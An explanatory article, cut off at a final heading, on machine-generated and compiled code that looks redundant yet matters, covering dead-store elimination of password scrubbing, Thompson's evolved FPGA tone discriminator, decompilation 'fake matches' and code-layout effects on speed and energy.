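# Code that looks redundant but is needed in machine-generated programs

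## What does it mean for code to look redundant and still be needed?

A machine-generated program is a program, a circuit configuration or a set of neural network weights produced by an automated search or learning process. Such programs often contain redundant-looking code, meaning parts that, on an ordinary reading, have no effect on the result. Most of this code is surplus, but in some documented cases the program failed or slowed down when somebody removed it. These cases range from a 1996 electronic circuit designed by an evolutionary process, which needed cells that were not connected to the rest, to graphics processor code written by AI agents in 2026. Code is load-bearing if removing it lowers correctness, speed or some other measured quality.

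Long before this problem appeared in machine-generated code, programmers encountered it in hand-written code, mostly through compilers. Compilers translate source code into machine instructions and delete code that looks useless.

### The result of a program and its other properties

A program takes inputs and produces a result, such as a number, a file or a picture on a screen. Running it also takes time, uses power and leaves data in memory. Two programs can give the same result on every test but differ in all these effects and in what they would do on untested inputs.

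Programming languages formally define which effects of a program a compiler must preserve. *General principles*, a chapter of a draft of the C++ standard, defines a program's "observable behavior" as the contents of its files when it ends, the order of input and output on interactive devices, and every access to data that the programmer has marked "volatile", a label that requires the compiler to carry out each read and write. The definition doesn't include running time, energy use, or what remains in memory afterwards, so a compiler may change these freely.

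Code can look redundant in several ways.

| Pattern | Example | Why it looks idle |
|---|---|---|
| Never executed | `if (1 > 2) print("hello")` | The condition is always false |
| Result never used | `z = x + 1`, with no later mention of `z` | Nothing reads `z` |
| Result overwritten | `y = 5; y = 7` | The 5 disappears before anything reads it |
| Multiplication by one | `y = y * 1` | `y` keeps its value |
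| Repeated check | `if (n > 0) { if (n > 0) ... }` | The second test always succeeds |

Dead code is code that never runs or whose result is never used. The first three rows of the table fit that definition; compiler writers call the overwritten assignment a dead store. The program does use the results of the multiplication and the second check, so they are not dead code, even though they change nothing.

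People often write dead code by accident. In *DCE-LLM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found it in more than 45 percent of the Java code in CodeNet, a large collection of answers to online programming problems. They illustrate it with a short Python function that puts a marker in front of a text and then tests whether the combined text is empty, which it cannot be. The function also computes a variable, `s3`, that is never used because the programmer later typed its name in quotation marks, which stored the characters "s3" instead of the variable's value. Deleting the unused line would not change the output, but it would remove the best clue that the output is wrong.

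### How a compiler removes dead code

The basic method is to work backwards from the instructions that certainly matter. Pfenning and Platzer, in *Lecture Notes on Dataflow Analysis*, use a small program that computes the factorial of `x`, the product of all whole numbers from `x` down to 1, with one useless line added:

```
1  p = 1
2  p = p * x
3  z = z + 1
4  x = x - 1
5  if x > 0, go back to line 2
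6  return p
```

To find which variables are needed, a compiler can start from instructions that have an effect of their own, which are those that return a value, choose where the program goes next, write to memory, or might stop the program with an error. The variables that these instructions read are needed. If a needed variable comes from a calculation, the variables in that calculation are needed too, and the analysis repeats this step until it finds no more. Here it reaches `p` and `x` but not `z`, so the compiler can drop line 3, an addition with no other effect. A simpler test, checking whether any later instruction reads `z`, would miss this because the program loops and line 3 itself reads `z` on the next round. LLVM's *ADCE.cpp*, a component of the widely used compiler system, takes a similar approach to the first method, treating every instruction as dead until the analysis proves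 otherwise.

The "no other effect" condition needs care. If line 3 were `z = p / x`, the compiler would have to keep it even though nothing reads `z`, because dividing by zero raises an error and that error is part of the program's behaviour. On x86 processors, even a plain addition also sets status flags that a later branch instruction may use. Pfenning and Platzer remark that this makes unstructured machine code hard to optimise, but that compilers avoid the problem because they only have to optimise code they generated themselves, under conventions that make the flags harmless. A search that edits machine code at random does not follow such conventions.

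Whether code is redundant also depends on the code around it. Another example from the same notes reads the first element of an array, at position `i = 0`. The compiler inserts code that checks that `i` is not negative, checks that `i` is smaller than the array's length `n`, and multiplies `i` by the size of an element to find the right address. Because `i` is always zero, the first check can never fail and the multiplication always gives zero, so both are redundant. But if two lines added at the end raise `i` by one and jump back to the first check, the multiplication no longer gives zero on the second pass, and a program without it would read the wrong element, even though the original lines haven't changed.

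No compiler can find every piece of redundant code, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. For any program P and any input, we can write two new programs. The first runs P on the input, discards P's output, and prints "done". The second only prints "done". These two behave alike only if P eventually stops, because otherwise the first program never prints. A procedure that could compare any two programs could therefore determine whether any program stops on a given input, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. The line that runs P looks redundant because its output is discarded, but deleting it leaves the first program's behavior unchanged only if P stops.

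The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but many individual cases are still easy. Compilers delete the code they can prove has no effect and keep the rest, so a fair amount of dead code remains. Chen and colleagues assembled 62 patterns of code that can never run, most of which both compilers and programmers' editing tools miss. One pattern rounds a number down and then tests whether the original is smaller than the rounded version.

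### The password that stays in memory

The standard example of a needed line that a compiler deletes comes from security. A program asks for a password, uses it, and then overwrites it with zeros:

```
char secret[64];
read_password(secret);
check_password(secret);
memset(secret, 0, 64);   /* fill all 64 bytes with zeros */
return;
```

Without the `memset` line, the password would stay in memory after the program had finished with it, where a later bug, a crash report or a swap file might expose it. But nothing reads `secret` after the line has run, so by the analysis above the line is a dead store, and the compiler removes it. The program still accepts and rejects the same passwords. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) use this case to show that a compiler can be "correct but insecure", where correct means that the translated program has the same input-output behaviour as the original. Whether a given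 removal of dead stores has weakened security is also undecidable in general.

The problem became widely known in 2002, when Michael Howard's *When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work* warned a security mailing list that the code looks fine until one inspects the compiler's output. The same month, a programmer named Joseph Wagner reported the problem as a fault in GCC, a free C compiler. The maintainers closed the report, GCC's *Bug 8537*, saying that the call to scrub the memory has no externally visible effect under the definition of C. When Wagner insisted, the maintainer Florian Weimer replied that it would be a bug if GCC implemented "Joseph D. Wagner's Imaginative Version Of C". The language standard supported Weimer, although Wagner was right that the line was there to erase secrets.

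Wagner's report also suggested a workaround, which was to add a line after the clearing that reads the first byte of the password and writes the same byte back. He wrote that the line "will do nothing" except signal to the compiler that something still uses the memory. CERT's *MSC06-C. Beware of compiler optimizations*, an entry in a set of secure coding rules, lists this trick among the things not to do, because some compilers clear only the byte that the extra line reads. These include GCC from version 3 on, and Wagner's report was about GCC 3.2.

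Programmers have since added other lines to stop the compiler from removing the one that clears the memory. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) surveys these techniques. The Linux kernel follows the clearing with an assembly statement that contains no instructions. The statement's operands indicate that it might read the memory, so the compiler keeps the clearing. Kerberos, a network login system, used a similar empty statement that left out the memory's address, and that version may fail with the Clang compiler. The musl C library runs its password-hashing function twice, the second time on a fixed test password. This second call, which someone tidying the code might delete, checks that the hashing code works. It also overwrites what the real password left behind, because it uses the same registers and the same stretch of memory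 as the first call.

Even among the eleven security projects that Yang and colleagues examined, only three cleared memory reliably. Four had a clearing function that could fail, and four had a sound one but did not use it everywhere. Failed attempts to clear private keys from memory contributed to a flaw in the remote-login program OpenSSH through which a malicious server could read a user's keys. Its developers fixed the flaw in January 2016.

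The 2023 revision of C added `memset_explicit`, a function meant to make cleared data inaccessible, and the GNU C Library adopted it in version 2.43, in January 2026. The library's manual page, *Erasing Sensitive Data*, describes erasure as a precaution against bugs, since no correct program could read the old data. The call is therefore useful only when something else has gone wrong. The page also notes that the function can backfire if the secret was only ever in the processor's registers. The program then has to copy the secret into main memory to erase it there, which briefly exposes it and leaves the original intact.

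### Programs without a stated purpose

People could at least argue about the line that cleared the password, because a person had written it and could explain why. MITRE's *CWE-14*, the entry for this fault in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, points out that only the source code, not the finished executable, shows whether the programmer meant to clear the memory. A machine-generated program may have no earlier text that records what was intended.

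Evolutionary search is the clearest example of how such programs arise. It starts with one or more programs, copies them, and alters each copy slightly by deleting an instruction, duplicating one, swapping two, or having a language model rewrite a passage. It then runs every copy on a set of test inputs and gives each a score. This score, called fitness in evolutionary work, is the number the optimiser tries to raise, such as the number of tests passed or the speed. The search keeps the highest-scoring copies, discards the rest, and repeats the process with those it kept, sometimes for thousands of rounds. Reinforcement learning also uses a score, but it adjusts the parameters of a model that produces programs or actions so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

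No step in this loop records what an instruction is for. Suppose one change inserts `y = y * 1` and the altered copy happens to run slightly faster, so the search keeps it. Suppose another change inserts the same line elsewhere without affecting the score. The search may well keep that copy too, since it is no worse than its parent, and evolved programs do accumulate a lot of this idle code, known as introns. The two lines are identical in the finished program. A language model may add a comment to a line it writes, and the comment may be accurate, but it is also generated text. The search kept the program because of its score, whether or not the comment gives the real reason for the line.

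Telling the two lines apart therefore requires an experiment. The usual one is ablation, which means removing or disabling part of the program, running it again, and seeing what changes.

The result of an ablation depends on the test conditions, and a judgment that code is redundant depends on the reader's model of how the program runs. The code may affect a part of the machine that this model omits. If a reader pictures the password program only as values passing from line to line, clearing the password is useless in that model, because it leaves out crash reports and swap files. Similarly, a reader who treats an x86 addition as just arithmetic overlooks the status flags.

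Code is needed, by contrast, if removing it would worsen some measure, on some machine, for some set of inputs. The clearing line is needed for secrecy but not for the program's output, and it slows the program slightly. Wagner's extra line protected the whole password under some compilers and a single byte under others. In the array example, the check that position 0 lies below the length `n` matters only when the array is empty. If the test set had no empty arrays, the program would score the same with or without the check, and an optimiser that also scored programs on speed would gain slightly by deleting it.

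## Why did an evolved circuit need cells that were connected to nothing?

The best-known example of parts that look redundant but are needed is a circuit from the University of Sussex. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes how Adrian Thompson used evolutionary search to produce the circuit, which tells two tones apart. A few of its cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. Later writers have often made the story more dramatic than the paper supports.

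### The chip, the task and the score

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry the user can change by writing to its on-chip memory. His model, the Xilinx XC6216, has a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and he used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell takes in signals from its four neighbours and computes a simple logical function of them, such as "1 if both inputs are 1". On each of its four sides, it sends out either the result of that function or a signal that arrived from another side, so a cell can pass signals between its neighbours while it computes something else. Each cell takes 18 bits to configure, and the whole corner takes 1,800. No combination of bits can damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

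The input was a square wave, a voltage that jumps between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles per second). The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. The task would be easy with a clock, the regular pulse that paces most digital chips, or with a resistor and a capacitor serving as a timer, but Thompson allowed neither. A cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, while a signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to measure times about 100,000 times longer than the delays of its cells. Thompson writes that many people thought this was impossible.

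The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. During each burst a separate device, an integrator, added up the output voltage over time and gave a reading. The score was:

```
score = | k1 × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings)
        − k2 × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) | / 10
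```

The score is the gap between the average output for one tone and the average output for the other, no matter which is higher. The constants k1 and k2 are almost equal, at 1/30,730.746 and 1/30,527.973. Thompson chose them by measurement so that a circuit that only copied its input to its output would score zero. When he set both constants to 1, small differences in how the integrator measured the two tones gave these useless circuits a positive score, and the search never got past them. He had also tried checking only whether the output counted as a 0 or a 1, but that failed too. He stresses that the score has to reward very small improvements.

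The best string of each generation went into the next one unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of high-ranking strings, often spliced together from two parents, with an average of 2.7 bits flipped in each. Testing one circuit took five seconds, so testing 5,000 generations of 50 circuits took about two weeks.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best one was more or less copying its input, and by generation 1,100 it held a nearly steady 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone. By generation 1,400 that steady output was gone, and the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Some of the later waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800 the high and low outputs had swapped, which didn't affect the score because it depends only on the size of the difference between them.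 The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

The waveforms look absurd because the cells were not behaving as logic gates. A gate consists of a few transistors that amplify their input so strongly that the output normally swings all the way to one of two voltages, which designers call 0 and 1. They can rely on this only if they follow certain rules, mainly that a signal may loop back to the gate it came from only at the tick of a clock, so that every gate has time to settle first. Thompson's circuit had many loops and no clock, so its cells could take any voltage in between and change at any moment. Design rules let digital designers ignore much of the physics, just as compilers can ignore x86 status flags. The search followed no such rules, so an analyst could not assume that the physics was safe to ignore.

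### Which cells mattered

Thompson first looked for parts that could not possibly affect the output. He traced every path through wires and cells that led to it, much as a compiler searches for the variables a program needs. When a cell's function ignored one of its inputs, he still counted that input as connected, because nobody knew how such cells really behaved in loops without a clock. Even so, only about half of the cells and wires had a path to the output.

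The tracing showed which cells could matter if signals travelled only along the wiring. To find out which ones did matter, he turned to a form of ablation that he called clamping. Each cell contains a one-bit memory, which the search had not used. Thompson could store a 0 or a 1 there and make the cell put out that constant in place of its function's result. A program then repeated three steps over and over:

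1. Pick a cell at random and clamp it to 0 or 1, also at random.
2. Measure the score.
3. Release the cell if the score has dropped, and otherwise leave it clamped.

As the clamps accumulated, the circuit shrank towards the cells it could not do without.

The score was noisy, so Thompson made these tests longer than the ones in the search to detect very small losses. Some losses were still too small to detect. Clamping a cell in the extreme top-left corner did so little harm that the program measured no loss and left the clamp in place. It did the same with the other such cells, and by the time it had clamped them all, the circuit was visibly worse. For example, if the measurement could detect a loss of 1 percent and each cell contributed 0.3 percent, every cell would pass as useless, although clamping four of them would cause a loss of more than 1 percent. This is one reason testing parts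 one at a time can mislead. Thompson settled these cases by hand, comparing several runs of the program and watching the output on an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to look for occasional spikes.

This left a working circuit of 32 cells. Most of the corner was surplus, including nearly all the cells that the tracing had ruled out. Thompson suggests that the number of working cells may be small because searches of this kind tend to drift towards designs that random changes rarely harm. A design with fewer working cells has fewer places where a change can do damage.

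However, the tracing had ruled out some of the cells that he could not clamp without affecting the circuit. He shaded these cells grey on his diagram. Clamping one of the grey cells in the top-left corner had a small effect, either adding unwanted pulses to the output or slightly delaying its switch when the tone changed. Clamping the function of a grey cell at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, even though none of its four neighbours used that function's result. Two live signals passed through this cell on their way elsewhere, but the clamp left them connected and changed only the unused result.

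Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives a simpler, popular version, in which the circuit used 37 cells, five of them disconnected, and could no longer tell the tones apart when Thompson disabled any one of the five. In the paper, the circuit has 32 cells (the 37 may come from adding the five to the 32), and only one grey cell is reported to have a severe effect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a scholarly collection of anecdotes, describes Thompson as disabling everything outside the main circuit because he assumed disconnected elements would have no effect. In the paper, he leaves them out of a diagram for that reason, but he then tests cells by clamping them, which is how he found the grey ones.

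### How an unconnected cell can have an effect

In 1996 Thompson thought that the grey cells probably affected their immediate neighbours, and he suggested two possible mechanisms, neither of which he had measured. The first was the power-supply wiring that the cells share. When one cell switches, the voltage reaching nearby cells can dip briefly and change their speed. The second was electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing voltage on one wire disturbs a wire beside it. Damn Interesting's account names magnetic fields as the most likely cause, which is more specific than anything in the paper.

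The circuit was hard to study further because test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, gives this as one reason for building a separate test platform for evolved circuits. An experimenter can reroute an internal signal to one of the chip's pins, but the extra wiring may itself alter the circuit. When Thompson and Paul Layzell, who also worked at Sussex, later analysed the tone circuit, this kind of probing sometimes stopped it from working.

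They began by treating the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates and drawing the logic diagram. It showed a group of cells that could oscillate and an output stage that turned the oscillation into a steady voltage. According to the diagram, the oscillator had to stop whenever the input was high. Its feedback loops ran through gates such as AND, where a single 0 forces the result to 0, and a high input would set off a chain of such forced results that blocked every loop within 20 nanoseconds. The output stage would also hold its value, so nothing more should have happened until the input went low again, after 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone or 50 for the 10 kHz tone.

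Measurements agreed with the diagram. During the pulse, the chip's power consumption fell to its idle level, the observable internal signals did not change, and a detector built for extremely short pulses found none. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output had taken the right value for the pulse's length, so something had kept track of the time while the whole circuit was inactive.

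Thompson and Layzell found that when the input drops, the oscillator starts up in one of two patterns, depending on how long the pulse lasted, and the output stage responds to the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds or so. The cause of the oscillator's starting condition is still unexplained. They ruled out hidden signals circulating in the loops and the chip slowly warming from its own activity. Their best guess was a stray capacitance somewhere on the chip that slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

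The analysis largely explained what the grey cells were doing. They were fine-tuning the delays on the wires that carry signals from the oscillator to the output stage. These delays are crucial because the output stage compares signals that differ for only a very short time. Every grey cell either lay right next to one of these wires or had one running through it. When Thompson and Layzell changed the delays in a simulation of this part of the circuit, the result was similar to what happened when they interfered with the grey cells on the chip. The effects of interfering with the cells were mostly small because a slightly wrong delay would cause an occasional error, not a total failure. In a circuit with a clock, such small shifts would normally make no difference because the signals have time to settle before they are used. It was still unclear whether the grey cells influenced the delays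 through the power supply or through coupling between wires.

The logic diagram did not describe a working circuit. Thompson and Layzell simulated the whole circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances, but the simulation never distinguished the tones. They also built the circuit from separate small chips, with the same logic and similar relative delays, and that version failed too.

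The circuit's ancestry provides an even clearer example of a part that looks redundant. Thompson and Layzell went back through the saved generations to the first circuit that responded to the tone at all. Its immediate predecessor did not respond and always oscillated at the same frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in where some cells got inputs that their functions ignored. One of these differences made the circuit sensitive to frequency, even though none of them changed its logic. This supports Thompson's decision to count ignored inputs as connected when he traced the paths.

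This partial explanation had a practical use. The search had tested each circuit for five seconds at a time, which gave little evidence of whether its behaviour might change after a week. But every high half-cycle of the input forces the gates back to the same fixed state, so Thompson and Layzell could argue, without knowing how the circuit kept time, that misbehaviour was very unlikely to build up slowly.

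### Other temperatures, another corner, other chips

A circuit that depends on delays of a few nanoseconds should be sensitive to anything that changes them, and Thompson tested this in 1996 by changing the chip's temperature. During the search, the chip's case had been at about 31°C (±5°C). At that temperature, the output was a steady 5 volts for inputs above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for inputs below 1.6 kHz, so the 10 kHz and 1 kHz tones were both well outside the range where the output switched. He then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and separately cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Heating and cooling moved the switching range in opposite directions. In the hot chip, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to zero for a small fraction of the time, and in the cold chip, the output for the 1 kHz tone showed brief pulses of 5 volts.

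The evolved circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range it was exposed to during the search, and made occasional errors outside it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* incorrectly describes it as working only at the laboratory's specific temperature. Thompson thought no one could reasonably expect a wider range, because the circuit's only measure of time was the behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature.

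Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip, where the cells have the same design but slightly different delays and capacitances. The score of the circuit that had been best in the original corner fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations produced a perfect circuit there. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original corner, its best member got worse, but another member worked perfectly. Performance also got worse on a different chip of the same model. The design therefore depended on the piece of silicon it evolved on, but a little more searching could adapt it to a new region.

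Every test in the search ran in the same corner of the same chip, so working anywhere else did not raise a circuit's score. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. He later built a set-up, which he called the Evolvatron, to expose circuits to varied conditions during the search.

By then Xilinx was discontinuing the chip's series, the XC6200. Manufacturers also stopped publishing the format of their chips' configuration bits and began to encrypt the bits, which made it impractical to evolve them directly. Such work became feasible again after 2015, when programmers worked out the format for a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

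Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used the iCE40 to check whether circuits still depended on the individual chip. They first designed a simple oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four chips of the same model. It ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6 percent, which has no visible effect in a clocked design but is large for a circuit that relies on raw delays. Then they evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. On two of them it gave no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to zero, and the circuit behaved normally again as the chip cooled. This circuit was much more fragile than Thompson's, but it had evolved for only 100 generations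 and was unsteady even at room temperature, so little can be learned about the chips by comparing the two.

Whitley and colleagues had not yet finished repeating the tone experiment, but *Evolution in Materio* had already described a looser version in liquid crystal, which used tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz and had mixed success. A closer replication followed in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), which presents a tone discriminator evolved on an iCE40 with a system that could reconfigure the chip over 130 times faster than earlier systems. This confirms that an unconstrained search can solve Thompson's task on modern hardware, but it would take a clamping analysis to show whether such a circuit also depends on unconnected cells. Modern chips have many unused cells that could have such an effect. Each block of an iCE40 contains eight logic elements, and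 Whitley and colleagues switched off all but one, noting that the idle seven might still help or hinder the search.

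## How can a line with no effect on the result still matter?

The clock in an ordinary processor protects programs from the small physical effects that Thompson's circuit depended on. But a line can still affect any of the steps between a program's text and its result. A compiler chooses the machine instructions and where to keep each value. The instructions then occupy particular addresses in memory. While running them, the processor predicts which ones will come next, keeps recently used data in fast memory, and chooses which waiting task to handle first. None of this counts as observable behaviour under the C++ standard, but it largely determines how long a program takes and how much energy it uses.

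### Lines that change what the compiler does

A line can affect the finished program even if the compiler produces no instructions for it. The clearest evidence comes from matching decompilation, which hobbyists use to reconstruct the source code of old video games. They start from a game's machine code and write C code that the original compiler turns into exactly the same bytes. In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described how a developer working on *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game, had greatly sped up this work with the language model Claude Opus 4.5. A match requires the "same registers, delay slots, and instruction order".

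Registers are the few dozen slots inside a processor that hold the values it is working on. Each instruction names the registers it uses, so keeping a number in register 5 instead of register 6 changes the bytes of the program but not what it computes. The compiler picks the registers, and hobbyists can only nudge it towards the right ones. Two versions of a community guide, *-O2 decompilation (for IDO 5.3)* and *-O2 decompilation (for IDO 5.3 and 7.1)*, collect ways to do this for IDO, a Silicon Graphics compiler that many Nintendo 64 developers used. Several of them consist of something that has no effect on the result:

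| Change to the source | Why it looks idle | What it can do to the machine code |
|---|---|---|
| Put a statement inside `if (1)` | The condition is always true | Change the order of instructions |
| Write the same expression twice | The compiler merges the copies | Change the choice of registers |
| Add `i++; i--;` to a loop | The two steps cancel out | Stop the compiler from unrolling the loop |
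| Declare an unused variable | Nothing reads it | Make the function reserve more memory |
| Put two statements on one line | C ignores line breaks here | Reorder instructions and, rarely, change registers |

The `if (1)` works because a compiler divides each function into basic blocks, stretches of code that run from start to finish with no jumps in or out. It can rearrange instructions more freely within a block than across a block boundary. An `if` creates a boundary, which evidently affects the compiler's decisions even though the always-true test compiles to no instruction.

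The explanation for duplicated expressions is less certain. IDO looks for repeated calculations and keeps only one copy of each. According to the guide's hypothesis, the compiler puts every merged expression at the end of an internal list and later assigns registers in that order. A second copy of `x + 1` would then disappear from the program but still change the position of `x + 1` in the list. In both versions of the guide, the register allocation section still includes the note "we really need to figure this out".

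While reconstructing an old game with some help from a language model, neuviemeporte (2026) found that changing a variable from signed (able to hold negative numbers) to unsigned made Microsoft's C compiler choose a different register. Neuviemeporte had tried the change on a hunch and had "no idea" why it worked.

Part of this work is an automated search. *Decomp permuter*, a tool that the guide recommends for the last differences that are hard to remove, makes random changes to a C file to bring the compiled result closer to the target. It adds temporary variables, changes types and puts statements on the same line. A temporary variable that remains after the search may have no purpose except its effect on the compiler.

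The hobbyists call a match that depends on implausible code a "fake match", and they treat it as unfinished work. zeldaret's *Misc FAKE fixes*, a change to the reconstructed source of a *Legend of Zelda* game, reworks many of them, though some only become what it calls a "better fake". One `if (1) {}` in another *Zelda* reconstruction carried the comment "Necessary to match". The line was needed only to reproduce the original bytes, so HarbourMasters' *Some if (1) {} remove* deletes it from a version of the game made for other machines, where the code no longer has to match the original.

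Most of these changes are known only to alter the program's bytes, which may not affect its speed. The `i++; i--;` pair can probably affect speed. Unrolling repeats the body of a loop two or four times so that the program checks less often whether the loop is finished. A line that prevents unrolling may make the program slower, or faster if the longer code fits the processor badly.

### Bytes that never run

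Other lines end up in the finished program but never execute. They still take up space, which moves everything after them to a different address.

Addresses matter partly because of branches, the instructions that either jump elsewhere or carry on, depending on a condition. A modern processor starts new instructions before it has finished the previous ones, so at a branch it has to predict which instruction comes next, based on what happened there before. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work it began on the wrong instructions and restarts from the right place, which typically delays it by ten to twenty clock cycles.

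The processor keeps the history of its branches in a small table called a branch predictor. Suppose the table has 1,024 entries, and the processor finds the entry for a branch by dividing the branch's address by 1,024 and taking the remainder. Each entry records whether the last branch that used it jumped. Suppose also that a loop has two branches, A at address 5,000 and B at address 7,048. A always jumps and B never does, so both should be easy to predict. But both addresses leave a remainder of 904, so the two branches share an entry. When A jumps, the processor records "jumped" in that entry and then wrongly predicts that B will jump. When B doesn't, the processor records "did not jump" and wrongly predicts that A won't jump on the next pass.

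| | Entry for A | Entry for B | Wrong guesses in a million passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 904 | 904 | About 2,000,000 |
| 8 unused bytes inserted between A and B | 904 | 912 | At most 2 |

The insertion moves B to 7,056, which leaves a remainder of 912, so B now uses entry 912. Each wrong guess takes 15 cycles, so the eight bytes save 30 million cycles even though they never run. Placing them before both branches would save nothing, because A and B would both move to entry 912. An insertion between the branches could also do harm if a third branch already used that entry.

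Real predictors are more complicated than this, but something similar seems to have happened in an experiment on energy use. In *Post-compiler Software Optimization for Reducing Energy*, Schulte, Dorn and colleagues (2014) applied evolutionary search to assembly code, the readable form of machine code, with one instruction per line. The search began with 512 copies of a program and copied, deleted or swapped lines at random. Variants that failed a test got a very poor score. The others were scored on their energy use, estimated from the processor's counts of instructions, memory accesses and similar events. After about 262,000 evaluations, a clean-up step dropped the edits that made no measurable difference to the score. Schulte and colleagues then measured the winning variant's power consumption at the wall socket.

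One of the test programs, swaptions, prices financial portfolios. On a 48-core AMD machine, the search reduced its energy use by 42 percent compared with the most energy-efficient version obtained from the GCC compiler. The optimised program differed from the original in 141 places. Typical edits inserted or deleted data directives such as `.quad`, `.long` and `.byte`, which place eight, four or one bytes of data in the program. These directives perform no calculation, but adding or removing them shifts the code that follows.

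Profiling showed that the processor guessed wrong at branches less often. Schulte and colleagues "believe" this accounts for most of the saving, which is a reasonable reading but weaker than a direct test. No single edit or small group of edits explained it. A separate search on an Intel machine saved 34 percent with only six edits and also made wrong guesses rarer. Both versions kept their savings on larger inputs not used in the search (42 and 37 percent) and gave the right output on every additional test.

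Data in the middle of code can also have a more direct effect. In blackscholes, another financial program in the same study, the benchmark's designers had added an outer loop that repeats the whole calculation, because a single run was too short to measure. On the AMD machine, the search inserted a literal address, which is data, at a point that the processor would reach while running. The address looks like a stray number in the assembly text, but almost any sequence of bytes is a valid x86 instruction, and the processor executed this one as a jump out of the loop, skipping the repetitions.

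Programmers sometimes deliberately add bytes that don't change a program's result, to help the processor's branch predictor. Schulte and colleagues point out that AMD advises programmers to put the prefix REP before a return instruction in certain situations. REP normally means "repeat", but it has no effect on what a return does.

### How far layout can distort a measurement

Almost any edit to a program moves something in memory, so a comparison of two versions also compares two memory layouts. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) investigated how misleading this can be. They wrote a tiny program that adds one to each of three counters 65,536 times, and timed it while varying the length of an environment variable it did not use. Environment variables are text settings, such as the user's name, that the operating system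 passes to every program it starts. The running time often changed by about 33 percent, and once by almost 300 percent.

The operating system loads these settings into memory before the stack, the area that holds a program's local variables. A longer setting therefore moves these variables to other addresses, where the processor may handle them less efficiently.

Mytkowicz and colleagues then tested whether the GCC compiler produces faster programs at optimisation level O3 than at the level below it, O2. They used twelve standard benchmark programs and varied the size of the environment and the link order (the order in which a program's separately compiled pieces are joined), neither of which should matter. For perlbench, a version of the Perl interpreter, O3 appeared to be anything from 7 percent slower to 8 percent faster, depending on the link order. For lbm, a fluid simulation, O3 appeared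 to be anything from 12 percent slower to 9 percent faster, depending on the size of the environment.

Most programs were less sensitive. On an Intel Core 2 processor, the median difference between the best and worst results for O3 was 2 percentage points when the link order varied and 1 point when the environment varied. On an older Pentium 4, the differences were 8 and 4 points. The best link order for perlbench differed between the two processors. Programs built with Intel's compiler had the same problem.

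Repeating a measurement does not remove this kind of error. Each layout gave nearly the same time on every run, so an experimenter who used only one layout would have seen a stable and possibly wrong answer. Mytkowicz and colleagues call this measurement bias. They reviewed 88 experimental papers from four leading conferences, and none dealt with this bias adequately. The median speedup in the papers that claimed one was 10 percent.

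The researchers could only partly explain the processors' behaviour. In a simulated processor, whose workings they could inspect, the speed of one program depended on whether its busiest loop fitted into a single cache line, the small block of memory that a processor fetches at one time. The Core 2 has a feature that might produce the same effect, but Intel had not published enough detail to confirm it. The stack's role was easier to establish. When they made the stack start at the same address every time, the size of the environment stopped affecting speed for every program except perlbench, which copies the environment into another part of its memory.

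Curtsinger and Berger (2013) found in *STABILIZER* that changing the link order could slow a program by as much as 57 percent. Their tool, Stabilizer, places functions, stack frames (each function call's share of the stack) and newly created data at random addresses, and picks new addresses for the functions and stack frames every half second while the program runs. One run therefore samples many layouts, and the effects of fast and slow layouts tend to cancel out.

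"Stabilizer: Statistically Sound Performance Evaluation" compared the O2 and O3 optimisation levels of the LLVM compiler on 18 programs. Nine programs showed a statistically significant difference, but three of those nine were slower with O3. Across all 18, the difference could easily have been chance: the p-value was 0.264, so if O3 had no effect beyond that of O2, a result at least this strong would still turn up about 26 percent of the time. A whole package of deliberate optimisations can therefore have an average effect too small to separate from the variation between programs and runs, though this does not show that O3 is useless.

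Four of the programs ran slightly faster with their code at random addresses than in their ordinary layout, even though Stabilizer slows programs by a median of 6.7 percent. Curtsinger and Berger attribute the speedup to branches that shared a predictor entry in the ordinary layout, like A and B in the example above.

These studies make the swaptions result more believable, because they show that layout alone can change a program's speed by tens of percent. They also show that such a saving may be fragile. Adding a line near the start of the optimised program, or linking its parts in a different order, moves the branches again, and some may collide. Stabilizer would probably remove most of the saving, because it would scatter the addresses the saving seems to depend on. The unaltered file still uses 42 percent less energy when run on the same model of processor.

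### A write that nothing reads

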